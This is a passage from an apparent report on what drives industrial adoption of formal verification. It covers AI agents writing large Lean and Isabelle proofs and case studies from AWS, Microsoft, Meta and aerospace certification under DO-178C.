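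Agents can move faster when earlier experts have already settled what to prove. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. CompCert had taken roughly 6 person-years by 2018. The agents started with its definitions, theorems and finished proofs, so the comparison shows how quickly they can translate a large proof, but gives much less evidence about how quickly they could create one.

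### How much cheaper proof has become

Lean FRO's slides give one direct estimate of the time AI saves. A borrow checker checks that programs use references to data safely. Verifying the one for the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. At 21 working days a month, that is a reduction of 74–79%.

In the earlier break-even example, a reduction of that size would make a proof worthwhile for the encryption library's developer, who needed a 60% cut, but not for the reporting tool's developer, who needed 90%. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI and assumes that maintaining proofs gets cheaper at the same rate as writing them. The big AI-written proofs are only weeks old, so nobody knows yet what they will cost to maintain over ten years.

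Running AI can be expensive. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion output tokens, the small chunks of text that a model writes. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the output alone would cost about $150,000. That is a lot for one theorem, though Lean's users had expected the formalisation to take years. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers formalised another well-known result in number theory in three days using three personal subscriptions.

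The Fermat project needed very little guidance once it was running. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led it, occasionally told the agents which parts of the mathematics to prioritize. But the first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. The platform maps which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what needs proving next.

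Fermat's Last Theorem is also much easier to specify than most software. Its statement takes one line, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, and it won't change the way software requirements often do. Lean's main library already contained a version of the statement for Anthropic to compare with.

### Whether ordinary engineers can do it

In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification and make it easier for non-experts. The successes so far mostly come from people who already knew a lot about formal methods, or who worked with a company that did. These successes show that experts can now do much more, but they don't show that other people can do without experts.

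In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) comes closer to testing what happens when the person in charge cannot follow the argument. Traytel develops AI tools for Isabelle but claims to be "quite clueless" about financial mathematics. As a surprise for a cousin in that field, Traytel asked Claude to formalise the main result of the cousin's recent paper. Traytel gave the agent a short instruction, many encouragements to keep going, and occasional reminders to check an existing library before formalising a new concept. Three weeks later, the agent had finished a proof of more than 100,000 lines.

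This is strong evidence that the person supervising an agent no longer has to understand the proof. But Traytel also says they are in no position to discuss the formalisation's mathematics, and the theorem's statement is rather complex. Isabelle can check that the proof is valid, but somebody who knows the mathematics has to check that the statement matches the one in the paper, and in this case Traytel could ask the cousin.

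An engineer who wants to verify a spending service is in the opposite position. They know what the limit is supposed to do but may not be able to read the formula that states it. Kleppmann expects AI to help by translating between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. If they are right, an agent can spare the engineer years of learning to write proofs, but the engineer will still need to learn enough to recognise a wrong specification, or work with someone who can.

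## What led engineers at Amazon to use formal methods

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that rents out computing and storage, have used formal methods since 2011. No regulator required this, and many of the engineers were ordinary software developers, so their experience can help show whether easier tools or stronger motives lead engineers to adopt formal methods. The evidence comes almost entirely from people who introduced or built the tools at AWS, and they mostly describe projects that worked. The bug counts they give are easy to believe, but they don't report how many teams tried a tool and gave up.

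### How TLA+ caught on

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, explain how TLA+ reached the company. Newcombe was unhappy with the bugs in several distributed systems, which spread their work over many machines that can fail separately. Newcombe did not at first consider formal methods, because engineers generally believed these methods suited only tiny problems and brought little benefit. A study by Pamela Zave changed Newcombe's mind. Zave had used a modelling language called Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, an admired protocol from MIT.

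Newcombe tried Alloy on a difficult algorithm and liked much of it, but found no practical way to describe the data AWS systems handle, such as variable-length lists of records with many fields. TLA+ could describe such data. The team had wanted a language that was simple to learn, but Newcombe rejected Alloy because it could not express enough, not because it was hard to use.

Newcombe then tried to persuade colleagues to adopt TLA+ and found that they had almost no time for it "unless compelled by need". That need arose with DynamoDB, a database launched in January 2012 that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Tim Rath, who designed the copying and recovery, had already tested the code with simulated network failures and written informal proofs of the design. Rath learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten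 machines, found a bug that could lose data and that design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. The shortest sequence that triggered the bug was 35 steps long, compared with four for the fault in the spending service.

Rath thought the TLA+ work had taken less time than the informal proofs and was more reliable. That makes DynamoDB an unusually favourable case, because Rath was already doing the same job by a slower method. Most engineers don't write proofs of their designs, so for them TLA+ would be extra work.

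With that success as evidence, Newcombe gave other engineers a talk called "Debugging Designs". He presented TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". A team working on S3, Amazon's main storage service, asked for help right afterwards. Its engineers had been thinking of writing a Java program to try every possible execution of a new network algorithm, so they already wanted a model checker. Fan Zhang wrote two versions of the specification in a couple of weeks and found two bugs. Zhang worked faster in PlusCal, a notation that is closer to ordinary code and is automatically translated into TLA+.

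Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, spent two weeks learning TLA+ and specifying an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found the bug in seconds. It then showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed did not work.

By 2015 seven teams at Amazon had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in their annual plans. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at every level, including beginners, got useful results within two to three weeks, some by studying in the evenings and at weekends. The engineers who designed a system wrote its specification, read the failing runs and updated the specification when the design changed. TLA+ could not help them predict slowdowns in which waiting customers retry their requests and add to the load. Newcombe and colleagues also warn that deciding what to include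 in a model is a special skill that takes practice.

### When more engineers tried it

The engineers who learned TLA+ in only two to three weeks had volunteered, and several had a dangerous design to check. Ten years later, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai (2025) reported that many engineers beyond the first teams had struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it, which they blame on its resemblance to mathematics. Marc Brooker had taught himself TLA+ after hearing about it at work and co-wrote the 2015 article, so the retrospective qualifies a claim he had helped to make. The early users seem to have overcome the difficulty of learning TLA+ because they had a strong motive.

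AWS turned to P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how most AWS developers already think of their services. AWS has developed P since 2019, and teams that build S3, DynamoDB, the Aurora database and the EC2 computing service have used it. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that anyone reading data would immediately see the latest version, and removed several bugs from the design before they could reach customers.

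This is some evidence that an easier language brought more engineers in. But Ankush Desai helped to create P, and the article gives no figures for how long people take to learn it or how many give up. The S3 team also had an unusually strong motive, since so many businesses keep their data in S3. Other engineers still use TLA+. One team modelled Aurora's commit protocol in both P and TLA+ and found a way to reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half. Speed improvements like this may appeal to engineers who care little about proof.

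Engineers' most common question about TLA+ was how they would know that the code matched the design. P's developers have also worked on this problem. In 2023 they built PObserve, which checks logs from tests and live systems against the P specification, so it can reveal a mismatch only in runs that have happened. P now has a proof tool too, but according to P's website, users must supply an inductive invariant. The invariant was the part of the spending-service proof that took the most thought.

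### Proofs that look like unit tests

AWS developers took up a different method for checking code. *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow* (Chong, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes how specialists at AWS checked C programs with CBMC, a model checker that analyses the code itself. The specialists wrote their checks in the form of a unit test, which calls one function with a particular input and checks the result. A unit test of the spending service might start with a total of 60 and request 30. The specialists' version, called a proof harness, would leave both numbers unspecified and state only the conditions they must meet, such as a total between 0 and 100. CBMC then checks every input that meets those conditions, with limits on data size where the solver requires them.

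The specialists mostly looked for memory errors and arithmetic overflow. The library they checked reserves memory for a list by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. On a 32-bit machine, 1,073,741,825 items of four bytes need 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the multiplication wraps around to 4, so the program would reserve memory for only one item.

One full-time verification engineer and two interns verified 171 functions in 24 weeks and found 83 problems. They rated only two of these as high severity and 50 as low. For each problem, they sent the developers a repair and a proof that it worked. The developers had reason to welcome this help, since they didn't have to fix the bugs themselves, and they accepted every repair.

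The developers also began to take part. They reviewed the proofs as they would any other code and added 89 contracts (preconditions and postconditions) to their own functions. They could write the contracts in plain C, and their ordinary tests checked them too. When the specialists proposed a rule for valid lists, the developers argued at length about whether an empty list could contain a pointer to memory. They were validating the rule, and they didn't have to learn a new notation to do it.

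The specialists also showed the proof results alongside those of the other tests that run on every proposed change. A typical proof took 88 seconds to run. That delay would frustrate someone waiting to try the next step of a proof, as the people in the ETH Zurich interviews were, but AWS developers could do other work while the checks ran.

Chong and colleagues ended by asking who would keep the proofs up to date once the specialists had moved on. In *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code*, Mark Tuttle, one of those specialists, reports that developers on three teams now do this kind of work themselves. More than 20 of them have written more than 800 memory-safety proofs in over 18 projects. This is the best evidence from Amazon that ordinary developers can take up formal methods when the form is familiar, though three teams are a tiny part of AWS. Part of the reason is that developers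 need little thought to decide on the central property, since no programmer wants a function to write outside its memory.

*Kani* presents a tool that applies the same approach to code written in Rust. AWS engineers have used it on Firecracker, the software that separates customers' virtual machines from the computers they run on. Kani's developers have added ways to prove properties without limiting how many times a loop can run.

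### A small program as the specification

The team building ShardStore, new software that stores S3's data on disks, chose a method its developers could maintain over full proof. ShardStore has more than 40,000 lines of Rust, and the team changes it constantly. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team wrote ShardStore's specifications as reference models. A reference model is a much simpler program that should give the same answers as the real one. For example, ShardStore's index keeps a complex structure on disk, while its reference model is a simple table in memory. A reference model for the spending service could be one number and one comparison, even if the real service used many machines.

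Testing software sends the same random sequence of operations to both programs and compares the answers. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before each release. When the answers differ, the software removes operations one at a time to find a shorter sequence that still fails. It reduced one failing sequence from 61 operations, including nine crashes, to six operations, including one crash, which an engineer can work through by hand.

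The specialists first wrote models in Alloy and other modelling languages they knew, but switched to Rust after talking with the storage engineers about who would maintain the models. The engineers also use the reference models in unit tests as stand-ins for the real components, so they often have to update the models to test a new feature. They would not have this daily reason to keep the specification current if it were a separate document in an unfamiliar language.

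The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching customers. Two of these were mistakes in the reference models, so the comparison can expose a wrong specification as well as wrong code. A human reviewer caught one bug that the checks should have found but missed, because every test had used such a large cache (a store of recently used data) that the code for fetching missing items almost never ran.

Two specialists each spent nine months on the work and a third spent three, for a total of 21 person-months. The storage engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before, then took over most of it. When Bornholt and colleagues wrote their report, the engineers had written 18% of the reference models and checking code, or about 1,600 lines. Four of them had written new checks for concurrent code.

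The storage engineers became interested after seeing the bugs that the specialists' checks found in the first component. They then asked AWS to block any release that failed the checks, and they started writing models for their own components. This fits the advice in *How to convince engineers that formal methods is cool* to find a bug in the company's current system. But the engineers might never have seen those bugs if AWS had not first paid for the specialists.

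### A tool that asks customers to judge

AWS also wanted its customers to benefit from formal methods. Customers write policies that control who may use their data, and the rules can interact in confusing ways. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* explains that few customers have the skills to state a security property formally, check it and work out why it fails. IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in 2019, therefore lists who has access, and the customer then decides which entries are intended.

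Suppose a policy allows requests from the office and warehouse networks, but a later rule blocks the warehouse network for everyone except auditors. The tool could report one entry allowing access to anyone on the office network and another allowing access to auditors on the warehouse network. The customer might not have realised that visitors using the office network could read the files. An SMT solver has checked that every request the policy allows falls under one of the entries, so a customer who accepts every entry has accepted everything the policy permits.

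Customers do not have to write a specification or know that a solver is involved. Within five years, the underlying analyser went from about a thousand solver queries a day to a billion. Much of that growth comes from checks that run automatically whenever somebody changes a policy, so it does not show that a similar number of people studied the answers.

Solvers can still fail when they are hidden from customers. If a solver runs out of time while checking whether data is open to the public, AWS has to assume the data is public and may lock out people who should have access. When AWS tested a new version of one solver, that version timed out on some queries the old one could answer. AWS kept the old version and ran the new one beside it. AWS specialists now deal with the instability that frustrated Dafny's users, so customers rarely see it.

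AWS could design Access Analyzer this way because every customer has the same question about a policy, which is who it gives access to. A company with its own spending service has no such standard question, so someone there would still have to think of the lock and the limit.

### Cedar and the authorisation engine

Cedar is AWS's language for writing permission rules, including rules that could limit what a program or an AI agent may do. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024, *Cedar*) aimed to make it pleasant to use and simple enough to analyse automatically. Specialists model Cedar in Lean, which people who write Cedar rules never see, and prove properties of the model. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, which the specialists compare with the model on generated inputs.

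The proofs uncovered four bugs in the part of Cedar that checks rules for mistakes. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley et al., 2024) reports that testing found 21 more in various parts of the system. The formal work was useful there too, because the model supplied the correct answers for much of the testing. It has also made some later work quick. *SymCert* reports that modelling and proving five analyses of Cedar rules took one working day, and that supporting each of three new features took four to eight days.

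AWS spent four years building a formally verified replacement for the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its own services. The engine makes more than a billion decisions a second, so a small mistake in an update could lock out customers or expose their data. By 2019, its engineers were finding it hard to make complex changes with confidence. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes the project. The paper's 38 authors include Rustan Leino, who created Dafny.

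The team first considered verifying the existing Java engine, but the available tools struggled with it. They rewrote the engine in Dafny instead, with about five lines of specification and proof for each line of working code. The engineers who ran the old engine needed to review the new code but were not Dafny experts. Dafny's standard compiler produced Java that was hard to read, so the specialists built another compiler whose output looks like code written by a person. This took about a third of the project's effort and did not make the proofs easier, but the engineers would not have trusted the new engine without it.

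Testing and validation took another third. The specialists had to work out what the old engine did, including behaviour nobody had documented. In early testing, they found 13 differences between the old engine and the specification. They later ran the new engine beside the old one on live requests and found seven more, all caused by mistakes or gaps in the specification. By the end, the two engines had agreed on 10¹⁵ live requests.

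Even this expert team suffered from unstable proofs. Most changes broke at least one, and the repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The specialists reduced the number of fragile proof steps from 41 to four by hiding definitions from the solver and spelling out more of the argument. In the part of the engine that handles text, this increased the Dafny code from 800 lines to 1,200.

The new engine went into service in 2024 without incident and was three times as fast as the old one. The project succeeded even though the tools were hard to use, because AWS had an unusually strong reason to pay specialists to use them. Few other companies could afford such a project, and fewer would recover the cost.

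### Who did the work

The amount that ordinary developers did depended on the method:

| Method | Who writes the specification | Who reads the result | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLA+ and P | Engineers designing the system | The same engineers | The same engineers |
| Proof harnesses for C | Specialists at first, then also developers | Developers, beside their test results | Developers, with help from specialists |
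| ShardStore's reference models | Specialists at first, then storage engineers | Storage engineers | Mostly storage engineers |
| Access Analyzer | The tool proposes findings | Customers | AWS, which updates the findings automatically |
| Cedar | Specialists | Cedar's developers | Cedar's developers and specialists |
| Verified authorisation engine | Specialists | Specialists, and operators who review the Java | Specialists |

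Ordinary developers contributed most when checking a design or a limited property of the code. When AWS wanted proof that a whole component behaved correctly, specialists wrote the specification and the proof, and developers reviewed code they could already read. An AI company that wanted a verified sandbox would probably need similar specialists, or AI agents that can replace them.

Most of these projects began because engineers feared losing data, customers feared exposing it, or AWS feared changing an engine that all its services relied on. Ease of use better explains whether the work then spread to other developers or stayed with specialists. The clearest comparison is between TLA+ and P, because Amazon engineers used both to check the same kind of design. But by the time AWS promoted P, it had many years of successes with formal methods, and these may have persuaded some engineers who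 would have ignored the same language in 2011.

Brooker and Desai still list steep learning curves, the need for specialised expertise and the lack of friendly interfaces as the main barriers to adoption. But they report that many experienced developers who join AWS have never encountered deterministic simulation, in which engineers run a distributed system on one machine and control the timing of every event. This method requires no formal logic or proofs. Better notation would not help those developers, because nobody has shown them the method.

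## What Microsoft and Meta learned from automatic checking

Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook) built tools that hide the logic from their users, as Access Analyzer does at AWS. Programmers run a check and get back a list of faults. If engineers avoid formal methods mainly because proof is hard, tools that require no annotations and show no proofs should succeed.

### How Static Driver Verifier works

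A device driver lets Windows operate a piece of hardware, such as a printer. Drivers call functions in Windows and must follow rules when they do. For example, a driver must alternate between acquiring a lock and releasing it. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) describes how Microsoft checked such rules with Static Driver Verifier (SDV) and SLAM, the engine inside it. Microsoft wrote the rules once, in a language similar to C. Developers supplied only the script that builds their driver.

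Suppose a driver contains these lines, and `x` does not change between them:

```
if (x > 0) acquire the lock
copy some data
if (x > 0) release the lock
```

The driver obeys the rule, and SLAM can prove it in five steps:

1. SLAM adds code to the driver that records whether it holds the lock and signals an error if it breaks the rule.
2. SLAM makes a simplified copy with the same branches and calls, in which every variable is either true or false. At first the only variable is "the driver holds the lock". The copy contains nothing about `x`, so each `if` can go either way.
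3. A model checker explores the copy and finds a run that skips the first `if` but enters the second, releasing a lock the driver never acquired.
4. A solver checks whether the real driver could follow that path. It would need `x` to be above 0 at the second `if` but not at the first, so the alarm is false.
5. SLAM adds "`x` is above 0" as a second variable and returns to step 2. The two branches now always agree, and the checker finds no error.

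This procedure is an abstraction-refinement loop. The result is a proof because the simplified copy allows everything the real driver can do. If the solver had found that the path was possible, SLAM would have shown it to the developer as a counterexample. Dafny's users do much the same by hand when they add assertions until a proof passes. The loop may never finish, since SLAM can keep adding variables, but it reached a definite answer in over 96% of checks on large classes of drivers.

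### The people behind the automatic tool

Microsoft's staff still had to write the rules, a simplified model of the Windows functions that drivers call, and a program that calls each driver as Windows would. The SDV team wrote the first rules with advice from Windows experts, and a senior manager said, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." In 2007 the team wrote guidelines and passed the job to two software engineers with no background in formal verification. Summer interns later wrote rules that found real bugs. Verification experts wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in SDV 2.0, which was released with Windows 7 in 2009. Engineers without a verification background can therefore learn to write specifications, at least of this narrow kind and with experts nearby.

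Microsoft could check thousands of drivers against each rule, which spread the effort of writing it across all of them. In one run, SDV checked 100 drivers against 80 rules in about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. While developing Windows 7, Microsoft ran SDV on its own drivers after all its other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, all of which it fixed. About 98% of the defects SDV reported in drivers for a newer Windows framework were real, as were 90% of those in older drivers.

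The rules also influenced the newer framework's design. When its designers could not express a rule naturally, they tried to change the functions so that they could. But Ball, Levin and Rajamani had no reliable figures for bugs in other companies' drivers, so the results mostly concern engineers at Microsoft, which built the tool.

### What replaced SLAM

Microsoft replaced SLAM with an engine called Corral in Windows 8.1. Lal and Qadeer (2014), in *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral*, compared the two on 59 drivers that the SDV team considered among the hardest it had seen. Corral was 1.8 times as fast and did better on every other measure:

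| Result, from 5,166 substantial checks | SLAM | Corral |
|---|---|---|
| Known defects missed | 181 | 23 |
| False alarms | 10 | 7 |
| Checks that ran out of time or memory | 430 | 209 |

Corral can give a weaker answer than SLAM. It limits how many times it follows each loop, and if it finds neither a proof nor a bug within those limits, it reports "no bugs found". But SLAM's proofs assumed that pointers set up outside the driver never refer to the same object, which was often wrong. Corral dropped this assumption, which accounted for 88 of the 158 defects that Corral found and SLAM missed.

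Dropping the assumption also caused Corral's seven false alarms. SDV hid the proof from its users, but somebody still had to judge the results. Two warnings could look alike, and only someone who knew how Windows uses the objects could tell which was real. Lal and Qadeer say that sorting real defects from false ones was the hardest part of their experiments.

Microsoft has since retired SDV and left it out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2. The *SDV Deprecation Announcement* names CodeQL as its main replacement. CodeQL treats a program as a database that developers can query to find suspicious code. Microsoft chose it partly because it works on more kinds of driver projects and lets developers write their own queries. But Microsoft acknowledged that CodeQL could not use SDV's rules directly and did not yet match SDV's queries or user experience.

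Several driver developers who replied to the announcement did not regret losing SDV. They said it had become hard to run, and one said it found fewer and fewer useful things. Another blamed years of neglect. These are only a few forum posts, but they suggest that an automatic tool can become unusable if its owner does not maintain it. One developer warned that CodeQL would "get run rarely" because it was not part of the normal build. Microsoft can overcome some of that reluctance by requiring the checks for certification, as it did with SDV. Its current guide, *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code*, explains how to produce the file that certification requires.

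### Hyper-V and the burden of annotations

Microsoft set a much harder goal for Hyper-V, which lets one computer run several virtual machines and must keep them apart. Microsoft and German research partners tried to prove that Hyper-V's code was functionally correct, using VCC, an automated verifier for C. Microsoft described the aim as verifying deep properties of the system, "not bug-finding".

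*VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009) shows how much people had to write for the checker. In one simplified example, a function sets a single flag. It has one working line, but needs four clauses to specify when a program may call it, what it changes and what is true afterwards. Two more statements suspend the data's invariant while the flag changes and then restore it. The real data structure behind the example has 98 fields, and many threads can use it at once.

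By June 2009, the project had 14 verification engineers. In about seven months, they had added 13,500 lines of annotations and verified about 350 functions, or roughly 20% of the code, at a rate of two functions a day for the whole team. Engineers spent most of their time finding out why proofs had failed.

VCC took an average of 25 seconds per function, but one successful proof had taken about 14 hours before the team improved the tools. Cohen and colleagues found that waits of more than a minute reduced productivity and that functions needing an hour or more were essentially intractable. The team hoped Hyper-V's developers would eventually maintain the annotations, but verification engineers were still doing that work.

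SLAM and VCC both checked C code, and SLAM later used Z3, the same solver as VCC. Driver developers using SLAM had an easier time than Hyper-V's engineers using VCC, mainly because Microsoft wanted to prove much less about drivers and because one set of rules fitted all of them. Hyper-V's engineers had to state what each function was meant to do, and most of those statements applied only to Hyper-V.

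### Verified code that other programmers can use

Researchers on Project Everest, which began at Microsoft Research in 2016, wrote new programs in F\*, a language designed for proof, instead of annotating existing ones. They generated C and assembly code from these programs, and other programmers could use the verified code like any other library. *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python now include cryptography from the project.

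The project also produced EverParse, which generates code for reading messages. Suppose a message starts with a number giving the length of the data that follows. If an attacker writes 200 but sends only 10 bytes, a program that doesn't check the length may read the next 190 bytes of memory too. The researchers worked with Windows networking engineers to design 3D, a C-like language for describing message formats. An engineer describes a format in 3D, and EverParse generates C code with a proof that the code follows the description.

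The researchers had already proved EverParse's building blocks correct, so each new format needs much less proof. Since 2021, EverParse code has checked the outer headers of every message passing through the network virtualisation software in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Engineers still have to write a specification, but it describes a format they already work with.

This took a great deal of expert work. The project grew to about 1.3 million lines of F\*, and much of the effort went into improving the language itself. Ahman and colleagues also found it time-consuming to work out what existing Windows components were supposed to do when no public standard described them. They never finished a machine-checked security proof for their implementation of the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a website agree on encryption keys. Later researchers completed one for a different implementation,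 building on Everest's tools and proofs.

Companies found it easier to adopt separate components than a large system that replaced everything at once. Practical benefits and ease of use also helped persuade people to adopt verified code, and a small trusted base was not always the deciding factor.

Microsoft's newer work on SymCrypt, the library whose proofs AI agents write in Lean, leaves programmers in charge of the code. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it was rewriting parts of the library in Rust. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, so the developers do not have to annotate their code or learn a new language. Rust helps because its rules about which code may change data remove much of the reasoning about pointers that made C laborious to verify.

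Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes Lean specifications that copy the structure of the public standards they come from, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line. Microsoft can also run the Lean specifications on official test cases. It has released complete proofs for the Rust versions of SHA-3 and ML-KEM, a method for establishing shared encryption keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. Preview versions of Windows already use this code, and Microsoft is extending the work to other algorithms.

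SymCrypt's developers do not need to read Lean proofs. Microsoft provides web pages that show what the proofs establish, listing each function's preconditions, postconditions and remaining assumptions, so developers can object if a statement is too weak. Microsoft gives no figures for how often they object.

### When Meta's engineers fixed the bugs

Meta's Infer looks for faults such as null pointers, which refer to nothing and can crash a program that tries to use them. Infer automatically works out preconditions and postconditions for each function, then uses them to check the functions that call it. In the OpenSSL encryption library, it found a function that could return a null pointer because of code four calls further down. The caller used the result without checking it. Infer's developers reported this and 14 other bugs to OpenSSL, which fixed them all.

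Meta's own engineers were less responsive at first. Distefano and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, recall running Infer every night on the company's whole Android codebase. The Infer team looked through the warnings and assigned 20 to 30 to suitable developers, who ignored almost all of them, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false.

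The team then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a code change for review, and posted its warnings as comments on the change:

| | Overnight list | Comments during code review |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Infer | The same |
| Rate of false alarms | Under 20%, by the team's estimate | The same |
| Who received a warning | A developer chosen by the Infer team | The author of the change |
| Share of warnings fixed | Near zero | Over 70% |

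Developers gave two reasons for the difference. A warning from the overnight list interrupted their other work, and they had to remember or learn how the faulty code worked. The warning might also be about a problem someone else had caused, perhaps someone who had since left the company. During review, developers were already thinking about the code and had usually caused the problem themselves.

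This was not a controlled experiment. The overnight list was small and covered old code, where a bug that had caused no obvious trouble might not seem worth fixing. Review comments concerned new code, which is easier to change before release. Other reviewers could also see the comments, which may have put pressure on the author. But these differences all concern the developers' work and their code. The analysis was the same, and developers did not have to understand its logic in either case. A better prover or a simpler notation would not have made the overnight list more relevant to developers.

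Infer's logic made it practical to check code during review. It lets Infer analyse functions separately, so Infer can check a change without analysing the whole program again. A typical check during review took 15 to 20 minutes, while a check of a whole app could take more than an hour, by which time the reviewers might have finished.

Lists of old bugs can still be useful to people whose job is to read them. Meta built another tool, Zoncolan, to find security faults in more than 100 million lines of website code. It gives security engineers a searchable list of every warning, but only about a third of its warning categories also appear during code review. Over six months, the checks during review prevented 211 severe faults, and the full list helped engineers find another 122.

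### What programmers give up for automation

Meta also accepted weaker guarantees to get a tool its engineers could use. Its researchers had planned to spend another year on a tool that could prove programs free of data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same data at once without protection and at least one changes it. Then engineers who were about to make the Android app's News Feed run on several threads asked for help sooner.

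The researchers gave up on proving that a program had no races and built RacerD, which looks for races and tries to avoid false alarms. Its reports led developers to make more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. Developers acted on only about half the reports, but said they valued them because races are hard to find by other means. An Android engineer said the change to News Feed would not have been feasible without the tool.

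A clean result therefore means different things depending on the tool, and the stronger guarantees generally require people to say more about the program:

| Tool | What people must say about a particular program | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | Nothing | Infer found no new fault of the kinds it looks for |
| SDV with Corral | How to build it | The driver obeys the rule, or Corral found no bug within its limits |
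| SDV with SLAM | How to build it | The driver obeys the rule, if SLAM's assumptions hold |
| EverParse | The format of its messages | The generated code follows the description |
| VCC | What each function requires and achieves | The code meets its annotations |
| SymCrypt's Lean proofs | What the standard requires | The code matches the formal version of the standard |

The spending service described earlier would gain only a little from the tools that require the least input from programmers. If two requests could read and change `spent` without a lock, a tool like RacerD might report a data race. A programmer could then lock each read and each change separately, which would remove the race and the warning. Two requests arriving together could still exceed the limit, but the tool wouldn't report this because nobody would have specified the limit or that the check and payment must happen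 as one step.

A company with many programs that use the service could borrow SDV's approach and write one rule for all of them, such as "never request a payment without an approval". An automatic tool could then find programs that break the rule, and developers would not need to write annotations. The company would still need a separate proof that the service itself enforces the limit.

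## What aerospace firms found when safety rules supplied the motive

AWS, Microsoft and Meta could decide for themselves how thoroughly to check their software, but a company that writes flight software has to convince a certification authority before an airliner may carry it. The rules come from DO-178, a standard that sets objectives for every stage of development and strongly emphasizes verification. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, knew of no deaths since 1992 caused by avionics software that failed to implement its requirements. But meeting the standard is expensive, and they say a project can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

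Aerospace firms have a strong reason to want cheaper safety evidence, yet formal methods are not routine in the industry, which suggests that weak incentives are not the main obstacle. Darren Cofer of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace wrote in *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), a CAV workshop programme, that big technology companies were using formal methods at scale while barriers remained for aerospace and defence companies.

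### What people in the industry blamed

*Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports interviews with 31 people in US aerospace, conducted for the Air Force. Fourteen were experts in formal methods, nine were novices, five were users and three managed users. They came from nine organisations, including NASA, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, but 11 worked for Davis's own employer, Rockwell Collins. Davis chose people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods or experience of them, so the study leaves out those with neither, as the later interviews with users of verifiers largely do.

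Asked what stood in the way, the interviewees gave 120 answers. Education was the largest category, with 27 comments from 20 people. Tools came second, and third was the "industrial environment", which covers schedules, contracts and changes of staff. The most frequent specific comments were:

| Comment | Times made |
|---|---|
| People need general education about formal methods | 7 |
| The approach has to scale to larger systems | 7 |
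| Decision makers see no advantage over testing | 7 |
| Companies need formal methods experts | 6 |
| Engineers need training in applying formal analysis | 6 |
| The tools are not user-friendly | 5 |
| Formal analysis is too expensive or too risky | 5 |

Five of the 31 people called the tools unfriendly, and three of those five named no other barrier. Novices complained less about the tools than others did, perhaps because they had not used them enough to notice the problems. Davis also noticed that most research money went into making tools more powerful, while nobody was funding work to update old interfaces or improve poor integration with other development software.

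The interviewees in *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* made 76 suggestions. According to the abstract, the three largest categories were education, better integration of tools, and evidence of the benefits. Four people wanted customers to require formal methods in new contracts. Davis thought a decision by a company's leaders could overcome most of the barriers from schedules, certification and cost.

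Some of the barriers came from the safety rules. Four comments were that proof earned no certification credit, so a firm could do the proof and still have to run all the tests. Certification authorities were unfamiliar with formal methods and reluctant to change, and some people wondered whether a certificate based on formal analysis would stand up in court. Certification gave firms a motive to look for better evidence but also made them hesitate to use evidence the authorities might not accept.

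### How proof can replace tests under DO-178C

The 1992 edition of the standard, DO-178B, recognised reviews, analyses and tests. A firm that wanted to replace tests with proof had to negotiate its own arrangement with the authorities. Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe how an international group set out to make formal methods a recognised approach. The group produced DO-333, a supplement to the new edition, DO-178C, which came out in late 2011. The supplement lets firms use proof as the main evidence for many of the standard's objectives.

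Under DO-178, engineers write high-level requirements for the software, then low-level ones specifying what each part must compute. Testers check the program against both, using normal and abnormal inputs. They must also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may never have been required.

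A proof doesn't run the program, so it has no coverage to measure. Moy and Ledinot explain the four activities that DO-333 requires instead. Applied to the spending service described earlier, they would look like this:

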